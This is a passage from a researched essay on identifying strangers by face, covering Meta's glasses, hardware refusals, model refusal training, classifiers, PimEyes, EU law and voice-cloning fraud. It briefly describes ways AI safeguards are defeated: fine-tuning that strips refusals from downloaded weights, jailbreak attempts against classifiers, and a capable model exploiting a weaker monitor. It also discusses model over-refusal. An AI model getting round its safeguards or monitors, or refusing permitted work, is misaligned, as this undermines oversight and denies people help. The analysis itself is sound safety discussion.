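Even if nobody could hide the light, people nearby could only object, turn away or leave, and only if they noticed it in time and knew what it meant. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that many people don't know. Ryan Osmond, a YouTuber, tested the glasses on members of the public and found that most couldn't tell when the glasses were recording. Meta is now running a billboard and social media campaign to explain the light, presumably because it agrees that too few people recognise it.

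Toluwa Omitowoju did not know that a man wearing the glasses had filmed her until friends sent her the video, when it was too late for a warning to help. She told CBS News that the video had probably received more than 200,000 views across several platforms.

The light also doesn't come on every time the camera does. It comes on when the wearer takes photos or video to keep or stream, but on most models it doesn't have to when the AI assistant uses the camera to answer a question. On the 2023 glasses, it comes on for both. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked all day, and that bystanders care much less about a translated menu than about a photo the wearer may share. Meta's distinction is a little unclear in practice, since UploadVR lists Live AI, a feature of the assistant, among the uses that make the light pulse.

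Meta's distinction makes sense for filming but not for identification. A face search needs a picture for only a few seconds, and nobody has to save it. The harm comes from what the wearer learns, so the person in the picture may object whether or not it is saved.

Meta takes the same reasoning much further in a prototype. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had built glasses with a feature called "super sensing", which collects audio continuously and takes a photo every few seconds so that the wearer can later ask about the day. UploadVR reported that an AI model would analyse the pictures and sound and send its analysis to Meta's servers as text. According to MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026), Meta executives do not want the light on in this mode. The company was still debating the privacy design and may never sell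 the glasses in this form.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in Fortune that the report appeared in the same week as the stronger lockout. If Meta did sell such glasses with the light off, people could no longer rely on an unlit light to mean that the glasses weren't taking pictures. Years of work on tamper detection would protect a signal with a much narrower meaning.

None of this would let the camera refuse a face search, which happens later on other companies' computers. To block I-XRAY, the glasses would have to detect where the picture was going or keep faces out of pictures. Meta says it does something similar to the second for AI features that leave the light off, taking steps such as removing key identifying information. That safeguard is sensible for reading a parking sign, but people would not buy a camera that removed the faces from family photographs.

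A person who gives up on the glasses can also switch to a phone, which, as Meta points out, has no such light. The light is still worth having against ordinary covert filming, and it barely inconveniences honest wearers. Someone filming with a phone usually has to hold it up, which gives people nearby some warning. Glasses take away that warning, and the light replaces part of it.

### Two older refusals in hardware

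Some devices do refuse a particular use, and two well-known examples turned out very differently.

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, noticed that a copier was reacting to a pattern of five small rings that appears on euro notes and several other currencies. In January 2004, Adobe acknowledged that its image-editing software, Photoshop, also had banknote detection, supplied by a group of central banks. Both kinds of detection are still in use more than 20 years later.

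Nvidia's attempt was much shorter. In early 2021 gamers were struggling to buy graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency earned by doing calculations. In February, Nvidia released a card that recognised these calculations and ran them at about half speed. The next month it mistakenly published test software that lifted the limit. By August, miners were getting about 70% of full speed from limited cards, and by May 2022 they were getting full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards.

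| | Recording light and lockout | Banknote detection | Mining limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device must recognise | A blocked or damaged light | A mark that central banks put on the note | The calculations used to mine one currency |
| Substitutes | Phones and nearly every other camera | Some image programs, but few ordinary copiers | Older cards and those of other makers |
| What honest users lose | Almost nothing | Some lawful pictures of money | Half their speed at a legal activity |
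| Gain from defeating it | Covert footage | One step towards a fake note | Up to double the income from each card |
| How long it has worked | Since 2023, with gaps | More than 20 years | About 15 months |

Sight of the purpose doesn't explain the difference, because both devices had it. The limiter recognised mining quite precisely, and it still failed.

Money explains much of the effort to defeat the limiter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a card earns $4 a day at full speed and $2 with the limiter. The owner of 1,000 cards then loses $2,000 a day, or $730,000 a year, which is enough to pay several programmers to work full time on defeating it. Once they succeed, other miners can download the result. Removing the recording light from the glasses was slower because someone had to work on each pair by hand.

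A counterfeiter gains much less from defeating a copier, because the copy still has the wrong paper and no watermark, and someone risks prison each time they spend one. The copier's refusal therefore only needs to discourage people who would try it on a whim with the office machine, and more serious counterfeiters face other obstacles. Its effect on the amount of fake money is hard to measure because central banks were also redesigning their notes. "Lasted" here means only that ordinary machines still refuse to copy banknotes, not that counterfeiting has been shown to fall.

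Miners, by contrast, were breaking no law and saw nothing wrong with using cards they had bought however they liked. Nvidia had little support in enforcing its limit on mining. It was also restricting some of its own best customers while selling a separate line of cards for mining.

The central banks had two more advantages that would be hard to reproduce for faces. They design the notes, so they can print a mark that a machine recognises easily, and they persuaded enough manufacturers to detect it that a counterfeiter seldom gains by switching to another copier. Faces have no such mark. A person could wear a badge marking them as not to be photographed, but it would work only if the makers of nearly all cameras agreed to respect it. Someone like Hoda, waiting for a train, would also have to remember to put it on.

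## What can the foundation model refuse?

A foundation model can refuse to identify a person from their face. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did so more than 98% of the time in the company's own tests. That refusal would not have helped Kashif Hoda, because PimEyes had already matched his face and I-XRAY's language model received only text.

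### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text it is given. Refusals come from a later stage, usually called post-training. For GPT-4V, people judged the model's answers, and an algorithm adjusted the model to produce more of the kind they preferred. OpenAI also trained it on sample requests. For example, OpenAI wanted the model to apologise and decline if someone uploaded a photo and asked for the person's personality type.

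The training samples have to resemble the requests the model will receive. OpenAI already had a collection of harmful text requests, so it made versions with images by replacing a phrase or two in each with a picture, and people discarded the ones whose meaning had changed. After training, the model refused 97.2% of requests for illicit advice. It used the short, plain refusal style OpenAI wanted 72.2% of the time, up from 44.4%.

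Developers can't write a sample for every situation, so they also write general principles in documents known as model specs. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares possible answers against written principles, doing some of the work of human judges. A model may not follow these principles, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

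Developers back up this training with classifiers, separate programs that score text or images for signs of a forbidden subject. A classifier can check the request, the answer or both. GPT-4V's safeguards included software that read any words in an uploaded picture and scored them much like typed text. Strictly speaking, a classifier is part of the hosted service, because it runs alongside the model on the developer's computers.

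Classifiers can be very effective where the forbidden subject is distinctive. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested them against 10,000 computer-generated attempts to extract forbidden answers, mainly about weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by about 24%.

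An extra 0.38% is a small burden for most users, but it is close to the false-flag rate of the invented filter discussed earlier. If harmful requests are as rare as in that example, most of the people refused would be honest. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* points out that a classifier built for speed may also be less capable than the model it checks, and that a sophisticated model could exploit the gap.

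### Refusing and being unable

A model may refuse to name a celebrity it recognises, or it may be unable to name them because it has never seen their picture. Most users see the same result either way, but someone who downloads the weights (the model's parameters) can remove the refusal and get the first model to name the celebrity.

A downloaded model still has its refusal training, but anyone with the weights can train the model further. Several research groups have shown since 2023 that a modest amount of further training removes most refusals.

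Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a sturdier safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological weapons, trained models from scratch on the rest, and then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this retraining, on 300 million tokens (words and pieces of words), outperforming earlier safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The filtering did not noticeably worsen their other abilities.

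However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers supplied it with the question. This matters in a pipeline because another component usually supplies that information. A developer could remove every mention of Hoda from a model's training data, and the model would still find his name in a web page that someone gave it.

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. *Access Controls* gives a pessimistic assessment of current methods because capabilities are hard to define, trace to particular data and remove without side effects. Many of the methods hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

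| Measure | What happens when someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusal training | It comes with the model, but further training can undo it |
| Classifiers | They stay behind, unless the new owner chooses to run some |
| Data left out of training | The gap comes with the model, and the new owner has to fill it |
| Unlearning | It comes with the model, but the knowledge may only be hidden |

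GPT-4V failed to identify faces partly because it refused and partly because it couldn't. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 misused for facial recognition* explained that the model could recognise prominent people such as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, because its training data contained many pictures of them. It could not recognise someone with few pictures online, and it fell far short of specialised systems such as PimEyes. For a private person like Hoda, OpenAI was therefore mostly forbidding something the model could not do.

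OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse when a user uploaded two photos and asked whether they showed the same person. A model doesn't need to know anyone's name to compare two faces, so leaving names out of its training data would not remove this ability. In principle, someone could use it to search for a stranger by comparing photos one at a time.

Searching for a face by having the foundation model compare photos one at a time would be far too expensive. If each comparison cost a hundredth of a cent (an invented figure), searching a billion photos would cost $100,000, while a face search engine does the same job for the price of a subscription.

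### Rules on naming the person in a photo

OpenAI tested whether the model would refuse to identify people in photos. The test used public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, and pictures of employees, who stood in for private and semi-private people. The model refused more than 98% of the time and never gave a correct name.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure only whether the model refused when it should have. A model that refused every question about a picture with a person in it would score 100%. OpenAI described its refusals about people as "fairly broad but imperfect".

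Broad refusals affected blind people most. Be My Eyes, an app that helps people with low vision, began testing GPT-4V with nearly 200 people in March 2023. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting 25,000 descriptions a day. They repeatedly asked for descriptions of faces, including their own and those of people they met, which sighted people can see for themselves.

OpenAI decided to work towards letting the app describe people's faces without naming them. This is a sensible compromise, since describing someone's smile can help a blind user a lot while being of little use to a stalker. But a blind user still can't use the app to find out which of their friends has just walked in. OpenAI said it hoped to find a way to allow that someday.

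Other developers set similar limits. In standing instructions published in 2024, Anthropic told Claude to behave as if it were completely face blind. Claude was not to name anyone from their face or hint that it recognised them, but if the user gave a name, it could discuss the person with that name. Google was stricter at first, and its chatbot Bard (now Gemini) rejected all pictures of people when it began accepting images in 2023. Google's 2024 policy on prohibited uses of its generative AI also forbids customers to track people without their consent, but that is a rule for customers rather than a refusal by the model.

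Anthropic's instruction about supplied names is reasonable and hard to avoid. If a user says that a photo shows their aunt Margaret and asks for help with a birthday card, it would be absurd for the model to refuse to say "Margaret". But the instruction also means that the rule against naming people from their faces covers only recognition by the model itself. If a face search engine has already supplied the name, the model can use it without breaking that rule.

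These rules are voluntary, so companies can drop them. When GPT-4V came out, Understanding AI's *We need to talk about facial recognition* argued that voluntary restraint by big technology companies was not a sustainable solution. Customers who wanted face search from a less restrained company could already use PimEyes.

OpenAI also has a general privacy rule, which covers text as well as faces. The October 2025 Model Spec lists it among the rules that neither developers nor users can override (OpenAI, 2025). The model must not answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is somewhere online. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, the model should give out the office phone number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal number.

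Some of OpenAI's examples are about refusing too much. In one, a user wants to contact a company's staff about a partnership and asks for everyone's email, home address, phone number and credit card details. The model should withhold the private details but suggest a proper way to make contact. OpenAI counts a bare "Sorry, I can't help with that" as a violation. Refusing to list estate agents in Plano, Texas, on the grounds that they are private individuals is also a violation.

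OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document now rests on five values, including harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

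Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. One change that bears directly on identification is that OpenAI, in explaining what its top-level rules are for, now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and less on preventing physical harm. Mowshowitz thinks this shift is a mistake. OpenAI also added that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. That could matter for an agent that calls a face search engine itself, but in I-XRAY the students had decided how to divide the work before the model was involved.

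Mowshowitz mainly complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. One such case is reading a few web pages and reporting who they are about.

### Why the rule does not reach I-XRAY

OpenAI trained GPT-4V to refuse to guess a woman's job from her photo, because a photo usually gives no grounds for an answer. I-XRAY's model also had to find a person's job, but the request contained text from web pages and no face. That text often stated the job, so the model had good grounds for an answer.

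Even a model that treated everything on those pages as private might have done the work. OpenAI's 2025 Spec allows the model to translate, summarise or reorganise sensitive material that the user supplies directly. In its example, a user supplies an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. Refusing to make the table violates the Spec. The exception does not cover material that the model would have to fetch.

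OpenAI reasons that a neater copy of the directory adds little risk, because the user already has the directory and plenty of ordinary software could tidy it. OpenAI also instructs the model to assume that the user has the right to the material.

This is convincing for a directory, but much less so for search results. Someone who has 40 web pages about a stranger doesn't yet know the stranger's name, and may not bother to read every page. The risk comes from the labour the model saves, which a rule about who already has the text doesn't account for.

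A stricter rule would need to distinguish I-XRAY's request from an archivist's, and the model has little information for doing so. OpenAI says in the same Spec that a model reached through the API cannot know whether there is a separate end user, or how its answers relate to what that person sees. OpenAI also tells the model to assume good intentions when a user's intent is unclear, and never to ask about intent to decide whether to refuse. Asking would help little, because a stalker could lie.

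The two requests deserve different treatment under the earlier decision rule, which is to refuse if pH is greater than (1 − p)V. If 1 in 100 people who ask a model to name a stranger from a photo intend harm, and each harmful success does $1,000 of damage, refusing is right only if the answer is worth less than about $10 to each of the other users. If only 1 in 100,000 people who ask it to find a name in some text intend the same harm, refusing is right only if the answer is worth less than a cent. These figures are invented, but the second proportion would have to be hundreds of times higher before a blanket refusal to read names made sense.

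### The developers on the model's share of the work

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Spec, "Not all risks from AI can be mitigated through model behavior alone." It gave spam and scams as examples of misuse that is hard to deal with in the model, because the harm depends on how people use the text afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists model alignment, safeguards that block requests, and monitoring of how people use the product.

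Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution says Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, since Anthropic and the businesses that build on Claude often have their own. It also suggests that Claude imagine a thousand people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would do harm. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would let them do so little damage.

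This is much the same as the reasoning behind the decision rule, and it is better than judging each user by a hunch. It also puts the developers fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor, who want most defenses outside the model.

Other safeguards are less reassuring for a pipeline than for an ordinary product. A bank that builds a customer service chatbot on Claude has its own reasons to stop abuse. I-XRAY's builders had no such reasons, so the model developer's monitoring was the only safeguard besides the model itself.

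That monitoring may also miss the same things the model misses. Suppose that a model stops 90% of harmful requests and a second check stops 90% of the rest, so that 1% get through. That figure depends on the two making different mistakes. If both have only a web page and a polite request for a name to go on, the second will pass nearly everything that the first did. A useful second check needs other information, such as the account's history.

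### Telling the model who is asking

*Access Controls* proposes checking a user's credentials only when an answer falls into a risky category, such as advanced virology. The developer would define these categories, and a classifier would detect which answers belong to them. The system would still refuse clearly harmful requests, whoever makes them.

The paper suggests starting with only two levels. Everyday questions and general programming would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require a working email address at a recognised institution and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it. Outside companies that already verify identities would do the checking. If the classifier was confident that an answer belonged in the high-risk category, an unverified user would get a refusal listing the missing credentials. In borderline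 cases the model would answer, and the system would log the exchange for review.

The more original part of the proposal is a classifier inside the model. During training, the developer would store what the model learns from virology texts in a small separate module, with a gate that opens whenever the model needs the module. When a virology question opened the gate, a program monitoring it would check the user's credentials and block the answer if they were missing. Because the model can't answer well without the module, the detector should be about as capable as the model itself, which addresses the problem of weak classifiers.

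The full design is untested. Its underlying technique, gradient routing, has worked in smaller models but may not work with these gates in a large one. The design might also help limit misuse of downloaded models. The credential check would not work on a downloaded copy, because the new owner would control the program that monitors the gate. But a developer could in principle delete the virology module before releasing the weights, so that the model lacks the capability instead of refusing to use it.

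The paper acknowledges problems with privacy, unequal access and mistaken blocks. Verified users would have their high-risk questions logged for audit, so a virologist would leave a record of the research they had considered, under their real name. Independent researchers, journalists and people between jobs might be refused only because they had no institution to vouch for them, and a small laboratory in a poor country only because it was not on an approved list.

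The most attractive use of credentials in face identification would be to help blind people. In 2023 OpenAI asked publicly whether blind users should receive special consideration in the rules on identifying people. An organisation for the blind could confirm that a user is a member, and the model could then name people for that user. However, the user would have to disclose a disability to get the feature, and the people being named would not have consented. The model could instead name only friends who had given the user a photo for that purpose, which would require no credentials.

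None of this would have stopped I-XRAY, because its request to read web pages would count as an everyday question. To catch it, a developer would have to treat reading about people as a high-risk activity, but then a family historian would also need a letter from a university before the model would transcribe a parish newsletter.

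## Can a face search engine stop people from identifying strangers?

PimEyes was better placed to stop I-XRAY than any of the pipeline's other suppliers. It had fewer competitors than the camera's maker or the language model's developer. It also received photos of one stranger's face after another, which were more revealing than street footage or web pages. PimEyes prohibits searches for strangers' faces, but does very little to enforce this rule before returning results.

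### From a photo to a list of links

A face search engine does most of its processing before anyone searches. Lewandowski (2025) describes the process in *Braucht die Polizei eine Datenbank zum biometrischen Abgleich?*, an expert report for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. A program called a crawler visits web pages, downloads their pictures and follows their links to more pages. Other software turns each face into a faceprint, a list of numbers that describes it. The engine stores the faceprint in an index, along with the address of the page it came from.

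When a customer uploads a photo, the engine makes a faceprint from it in the same way and searches the index for the closest faceprints. It then shows thumbnails of the matching pictures, with links.

The closeness of two faceprints is a matter of arithmetic. Perera, Pantidi and Regenbrecht (2026), in *Why Do You Know That About Me?*, built face recognition glasses with free software that describes each face by 128 numbers. Suppose there were only three. Two photos of one man might give (0.31, 0.82, 0.10) and (0.29, 0.80, 0.13), and a photo of another man (0.70, 0.25, 0.55). A common measure of the distance between faceprints a and b is

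d(a, b) = √( Σ<sub>i</sub> (a<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>i</sub>)² )

The first man's two photos are 0.04 apart, but the first of them is 0.82 from the other man's.

Unlike face search engines, ordinary image search engines such as Google and Bing rely on the text around a picture and on simple features such as outlines and colours. When Lewandowski gave them a black-and-white portrait, they returned black-and-white portraits of other people in similar poses. A face search can find the same person even if they have a new haircut or live under another name.

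A face search engine also returns photos of people who merely look like the person being searched for. PimEyes' home page, *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search*, advertises more than 10 billion images. If the software confused two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons (an invented rate), each search would turn up about 1,000 wrong faces. The engine therefore ranks its matches and leaves the customer to judge them. Michigan Public (2023) showed a set of PimEyes results that included photos of other people. The home page gives two accuracy figures for the engine, 99.5% and 98%, and neither means much unless the reader knows what it measures.

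### Why the index is hard to replace

Comparing faces is the easy part of identifying a stranger. Perera and colleagues' glasses worked in a public café after training on about 150 images of each person, but they could recognise only people the researchers had already enrolled. The researchers subscribed to PimEyes to find out what the web held about their participants.

Without an index, each face would have required a new search of the web. If a computer needed a tenth of a second to download and check each picture, it would take about 32 years to get through 10 billion pictures. A thousand computers would take nearly 12 days per face. Lewandowski estimates that a live search of the whole web would take months or even years, by which time many of the pages would have changed.

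Building a face search index takes a lot of money and equipment, and keeping it current takes more. Two students could not build one in a weekend, but a company that already holds billions of its users' photos, as Meta does, could skip much of the crawling.

PimEyes has competitors. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, sent a questionnaire to nine web-based face search services. Three completed it and a fourth replied by email. One rival, FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search*, openly offers an API. Biometric Update reports that police in New Zealand found their staff had visited PimEyes almost 400 times and FaceCheck.ID almost 300 times, although the force thought it unlikely that anyone had used the scanning features.

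If PimEyes alone refused, many misusers would therefore go to another site. All nine sites seem unlikely to refuse together, since most of them didn't fill in a journalist's questionnaire.

After I-XRAY, Gobronidze told Biometric Update that the students could have managed without PimEyes, because other face recognition engines were 20 to 35 percent more accurate. His argument is less convincing than Meta's point about cameras, because some of the most powerful face search services don't sell to the public.

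### What PimEyes's controls could have caught

In Biometric Update's *PimEyes owner insists on ‘ethical use’ of facial recognition search site*, PimEyes owner Gobronidze says the company's rule is that people should search only for their own faces or those of people who have consented. Customers tick a few boxes to accept the terms before they search.

Perera and colleagues followed this rule by telling participants beforehand how they would use the photos and letting them withdraw. Nguyen and Ardayfio broke it. Both groups uploaded photos of other people's faces and ticked the boxes, so PimEyes received much the same thing from each. The terms may deter someone who hadn't thought about consent, and they give PimEyes grounds to close an account, but PimEyes could not have used them to detect a violation when either group searched.

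When people used PimEyes to try to identify rioters at the US Capitol, the company said this was unavoidable because it couldn't verify who was searching for a given face, ABC 17 News reported in *Anyone can use this powerful facial-recognition tool — and that’s a problem*.

PimEyes already compares faces, so it could ask the customer to take a live selfie and check it against the uploaded photo. YouTube does something similar for creators who want to find AI-made videos of themselves, requiring both an identity document and a selfie video. A determined person might fool the check, but I-XRAY as built would have failed because Nguyen could not have supplied a live selfie of Hoda. A woman looking for intimate pictures of herself would lose very little, since she already has to upload her face.

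Other honest users would lose more from a selfie check, which would stop people from investigating a suspicious dating profile. PimEyes is best known in Germany for a search that turned up recent pictures of Daniela Klette, a former member of the Red Army Faction militant group who had been in hiding for decades. A selfie check would have stopped that search too.

PimEyes would also lose customers if it added the check. Its home page offers plans with 75, 125 or unlimited searches a day, more than most people need to look for their own face, and promotes the service to private investigators.

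The daily limits do little against someone with a particular target, such as a stalker, who may need only one search. In Germany, the plan that allows 75 searches a day costs €32.90 a month, or about 1.5 cents a search for a customer who uses all of them. That limit would matter more to someone trying to identify a million people, which would take more than 36 years on a single account, but the most expensive plan has no daily limit.

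The lack of an API makes the same kind of bulk use harder. *Large image datasets* (2020) warned that anyone could pay a small fee to use a face search engine's API and automatically identify the people in ImageNet, a huge collection of photos for AI research. PimEyes now offers access only through its website, and Gobronidze said that running I-XRAY on a larger scale would require an API. That may be right, but the students looked up people on a train platform without one. The paid plans also remove the CAPTCHA, a puzzle that checks whether a visitor is human, which seems inconsistent with a concern about automated searching.

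PimEyes says it uses an AI-based monitoring system to detect unauthorised searches, according to DeleteMe, a company that removes personal data from websites. An obvious warning sign would be an account that searches for many different faces. If PimEyes investigated every account that searched for more than five people, it would probably notice a project like I-XRAY. It would also flag Perera and colleagues, who had 54 participants. It would miss a man who searches only for his former partner, because his account would look the same as one she used to search for her own face.

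Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. PimEyes promises on its home page that it never stores uploaded images and discards searches once it has returned the results. If so, it has little history to examine when someone complains. Perera and colleagues describe a different privacy policy, under which PimEyes deletes images and search data within 30 days of a customer closing the account. This implies that it keeps some of that data until then.

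The block on searches for children is better suited to what PimEyes can observe. The company can roughly estimate someone's age from the photo itself, so it can refuse without working out who is searching or why. Malwarebytes' *Face search engine PimEyes stops searches of children’s faces* reports that Gobronidze called the block part of a "no harm policy". By then PimEyes had banned more than 200 accounts for inappropriate searches of children, according to *Face search engine PimEyes blocks searches of children’s faces*, a 2023 news story. Parents who had used the site to find pictures of their children that they hadn't known about could no longer do so.

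The block was imperfect at first. In the same story's test with childhood photos of twins, PimEyes blocked one search and allowed the other, which returned dozens of pictures. Two searches are too few to estimate an error rate. Gobronidze said the company was still improving its detection, but better detection would not have helped Hoda, who is an adult.

After I-XRAY, PimEyes banned two accounts connected with the students, began investigating six more and promised stricter security. It could presumably find those accounts because the students had posted a video about what they were doing, which a stalker wouldn't do.

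Opt-outs protect a person regardless of who is searching, but the person has to know that PimEyes exists and trust it with a photo. Opt-outs also depend on the engine recognising the person every time. If it recognises and hides each photo of someone who has opted out with 95% probability, and the errors are independent, the chance of hiding all 20 photos of a person is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36%. Refusing the whole search whenever the uploaded face matches someone on the opt-out list would be safer, because the engine would have one chance to make a mistake instead of 20.

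### Companies that choose their customers

Clearview AI, an American company that European regulators have fined heavily for collecting people's photos, says its database holds more than 60 billion images. It sells access mainly to police and other government agencies. In its early days, though, investors and their friends also had the app, and one billionaire used it to identify the man his daughter was having dinner with.

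In 2022, Clearview settled a lawsuit brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. It agreed to a permanent ban on offering its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. It also agreed not to sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years.

This is a much stronger barrier than a tick box. A stalker can't simply subscribe, and a police department has a reason to check what its officers are doing. In 2024 an officer in Evansville, Indiana, resigned after an audit found that he had used Clearview for personal searches. The audit came too late to prevent those searches, but PimEyes customers have no employer reviewing theirs.

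However, allowing only the police to use Clearview doesn't limit what they try to find out. US immigration authorities bought access to it in 2025, partly to identify people suspected of assaulting officers. Someone worried about being identified at a protest may be more afraid of Clearview's approved customers than of a stranger with a PimEyes account.

In 2020, Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling face recognition to American police departments, at least for criminal investigations. Amazon meant its pause to last a year but extended it indefinitely in 2021. Its terms make an exception for finding missing people. In 2022, Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for permission to use its face identification tools, and withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender. Both companies' restrictions were still in force in 2025.

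Microsoft and Amazon are guarding against different dangers than Clearview is. They were responding mainly to fears of police surveillance and wrongful arrests. Their products also don't come with a collection of faces to search, which is the part that matters most to a stalker. Customers have to supply their own.

### The European ban on scraped face databases

The European Union's AI Act bans the construction of some face databases altogether. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out four conditions, all of which must hold:

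1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system creates or expands a face recognition database.
3. It does so by untargeted scraping, which means gathering as much as possible without focusing on particular people.
4. The pictures come from the internet or from security cameras.

The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Because it covers building the index rather than each search, it doesn't require anyone to judge a customer's purpose. For the same reason, a selfie check probably wouldn't make PimEyes lawful. The ban would also prevent honest uses, including a woman's search for pictures of herself.

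*Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026), published by the German news site netzpolitik.org, concludes that PimEyes very probably relies on the technology the law forbids. The ban doesn't cover scraping without AI, so PimEyes might argue that its crawler is ordinary software and that AI is used only afterwards. Future of Privacy Forum also sees a possible gap for using databases that already existed when the ban took effect. That gap doesn't seem to cover PimEyes, which advertises more than 50 million index updates a day and is presumably still adding faces.

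Gobronidze has also denied that PimEyes does biometric recognition, which means identifying people from measurements of their bodies. After I-XRAY, he told Biometric Update that the service focused on "photographic analysis". His denial is hard to reconcile with his company's home page, which calls PimEyes an advanced face recognition search engine. Lewandowski says it compares biometric templates (faceprints) made from the proportions of the face, and therefore classes it as face recognition software. Köver similarly says that PimEyes measures features such as the distances between the eyes, nose and mouth.

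The denial wouldn't help much under the AI Act. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a database counts as a face recognition database if it can be used for that purpose, whatever else it is for. The word "biometric" matters more under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which gives special protection to biometric data that identifies people.

So far the ban has had little visible effect on PimEyes. Germany had no agency responsible for enforcing it until the summer of 2026, when the government gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telephone and energy networks. In October, 20 months after the ban took effect, PimEyes was still selling its monthly subscription to people in Germany.

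The agency told Köver that it had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not discuss planned or current proceedings. It doesn't need a complaint to investigate, and it could start by demanding documents to determine whether the ban applies. It may already be doing so. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only if an authority decides to pursue the case.

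In April 2026, Biometric Update reported on German cabinet proposals to let federal police compare suspects' faces with publicly available pictures online. Civil society groups warned that this could lead the authorities to hire Clearview or PimEyes. Lewandowski's report on this kind of police search concluded that nobody could do it in practice without building a database. According to a Bundestag paper, the German parliament's research service largely accepted this technical assessment in January but thought the law might permit a database in some situations.

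### A lawsuit over an older complaint

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, is supporting a separate attempt to get the authorities to act. In July 2020, years before the AI Act existed, Matthias Marx, one of the club's spokespeople, filed a GDPR complaint about PimEyes with Hamburg's data protection authority. The authority closed the case in November 2025. On April 30, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb sued the authority, with Marx as the claimant (kantorkel, 2026, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*).

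noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* reports that the authority agrees with Marx that PimEyes's practices are unlawful and that the company should have answered his request to see and delete his data. But the authority sent only an information letter, on the grounds that PimEyes was in Dubai and didn't respond to enquiries. During the five-year case, PimEyes also gave its location as Poland, the Seychelles and Belize.

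Hamburg's data protection authority had been firmer with Clearview. After an 11-month investigation, it ordered the American company to delete Marx's faceprint, according to Biometric Update's *Delete one person’s biometric records, German Data Protection Authority orders Clearview AI*. The order did not cover anyone else in the database.

PimEyes keeps changing its address, so an authority's reluctance to spend money chasing it is understandable. But the company still needs other businesses to host its data and handle its customers' payments, and some of them may be easier to find. noyb suggests freezing the company's funds in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian managing director personally. If the lawsuit succeeds, the Hamburg authority will have to reconsider Marx's complaint.

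## Do voice cloning services prevent copying a voice without consent?

Many voice cloning services do very little to check that the speaker consents. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, a March 2025 assessment by the American non-profit Consumer Reports, four of six leading services took no basic steps to stop customers from copying someone else's voice. The other two required a recording as evidence of consent, a much better safeguard that takes honest customers about a minute. Several large companies now use some version of it. But a fraudster can still use a less careful service, or download an open-weight model and run it without any checks.

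### From a video clip to a wire transfer

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He then played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that Del Mastro followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When her daughter didn't appear at the grocery store where the man had promised to release her, Del Mastro phoned her and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

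A fraud like this starts with a recording of the voice, often from a video on social media. As with I-XRAY, each company that handles a later step knows little about the other steps. The cloning service receives a clip and some text, and the bank receives an instruction from its real customer, who has the right password and wants to pay.

The first step in cloning a voice, getting a recording of it, is very hard to prevent. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams*, Steve Grobman, chief technology officer of the security company McAfee, acknowledges that people can't realistically erase their voices from the internet. A clone needs so little audio that they would have to remove nearly every recording.

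### Why a few seconds are enough

Developers train a cloning model on recordings of many people and transcripts of what they say. The model learns which features of a sound belong to the word and which belong to the speaker, such as pitch, timbre and rhythm. The trained model can already produce fluent speech, so a customer's clip only has to show where the new voice lies among the voices in the training data.

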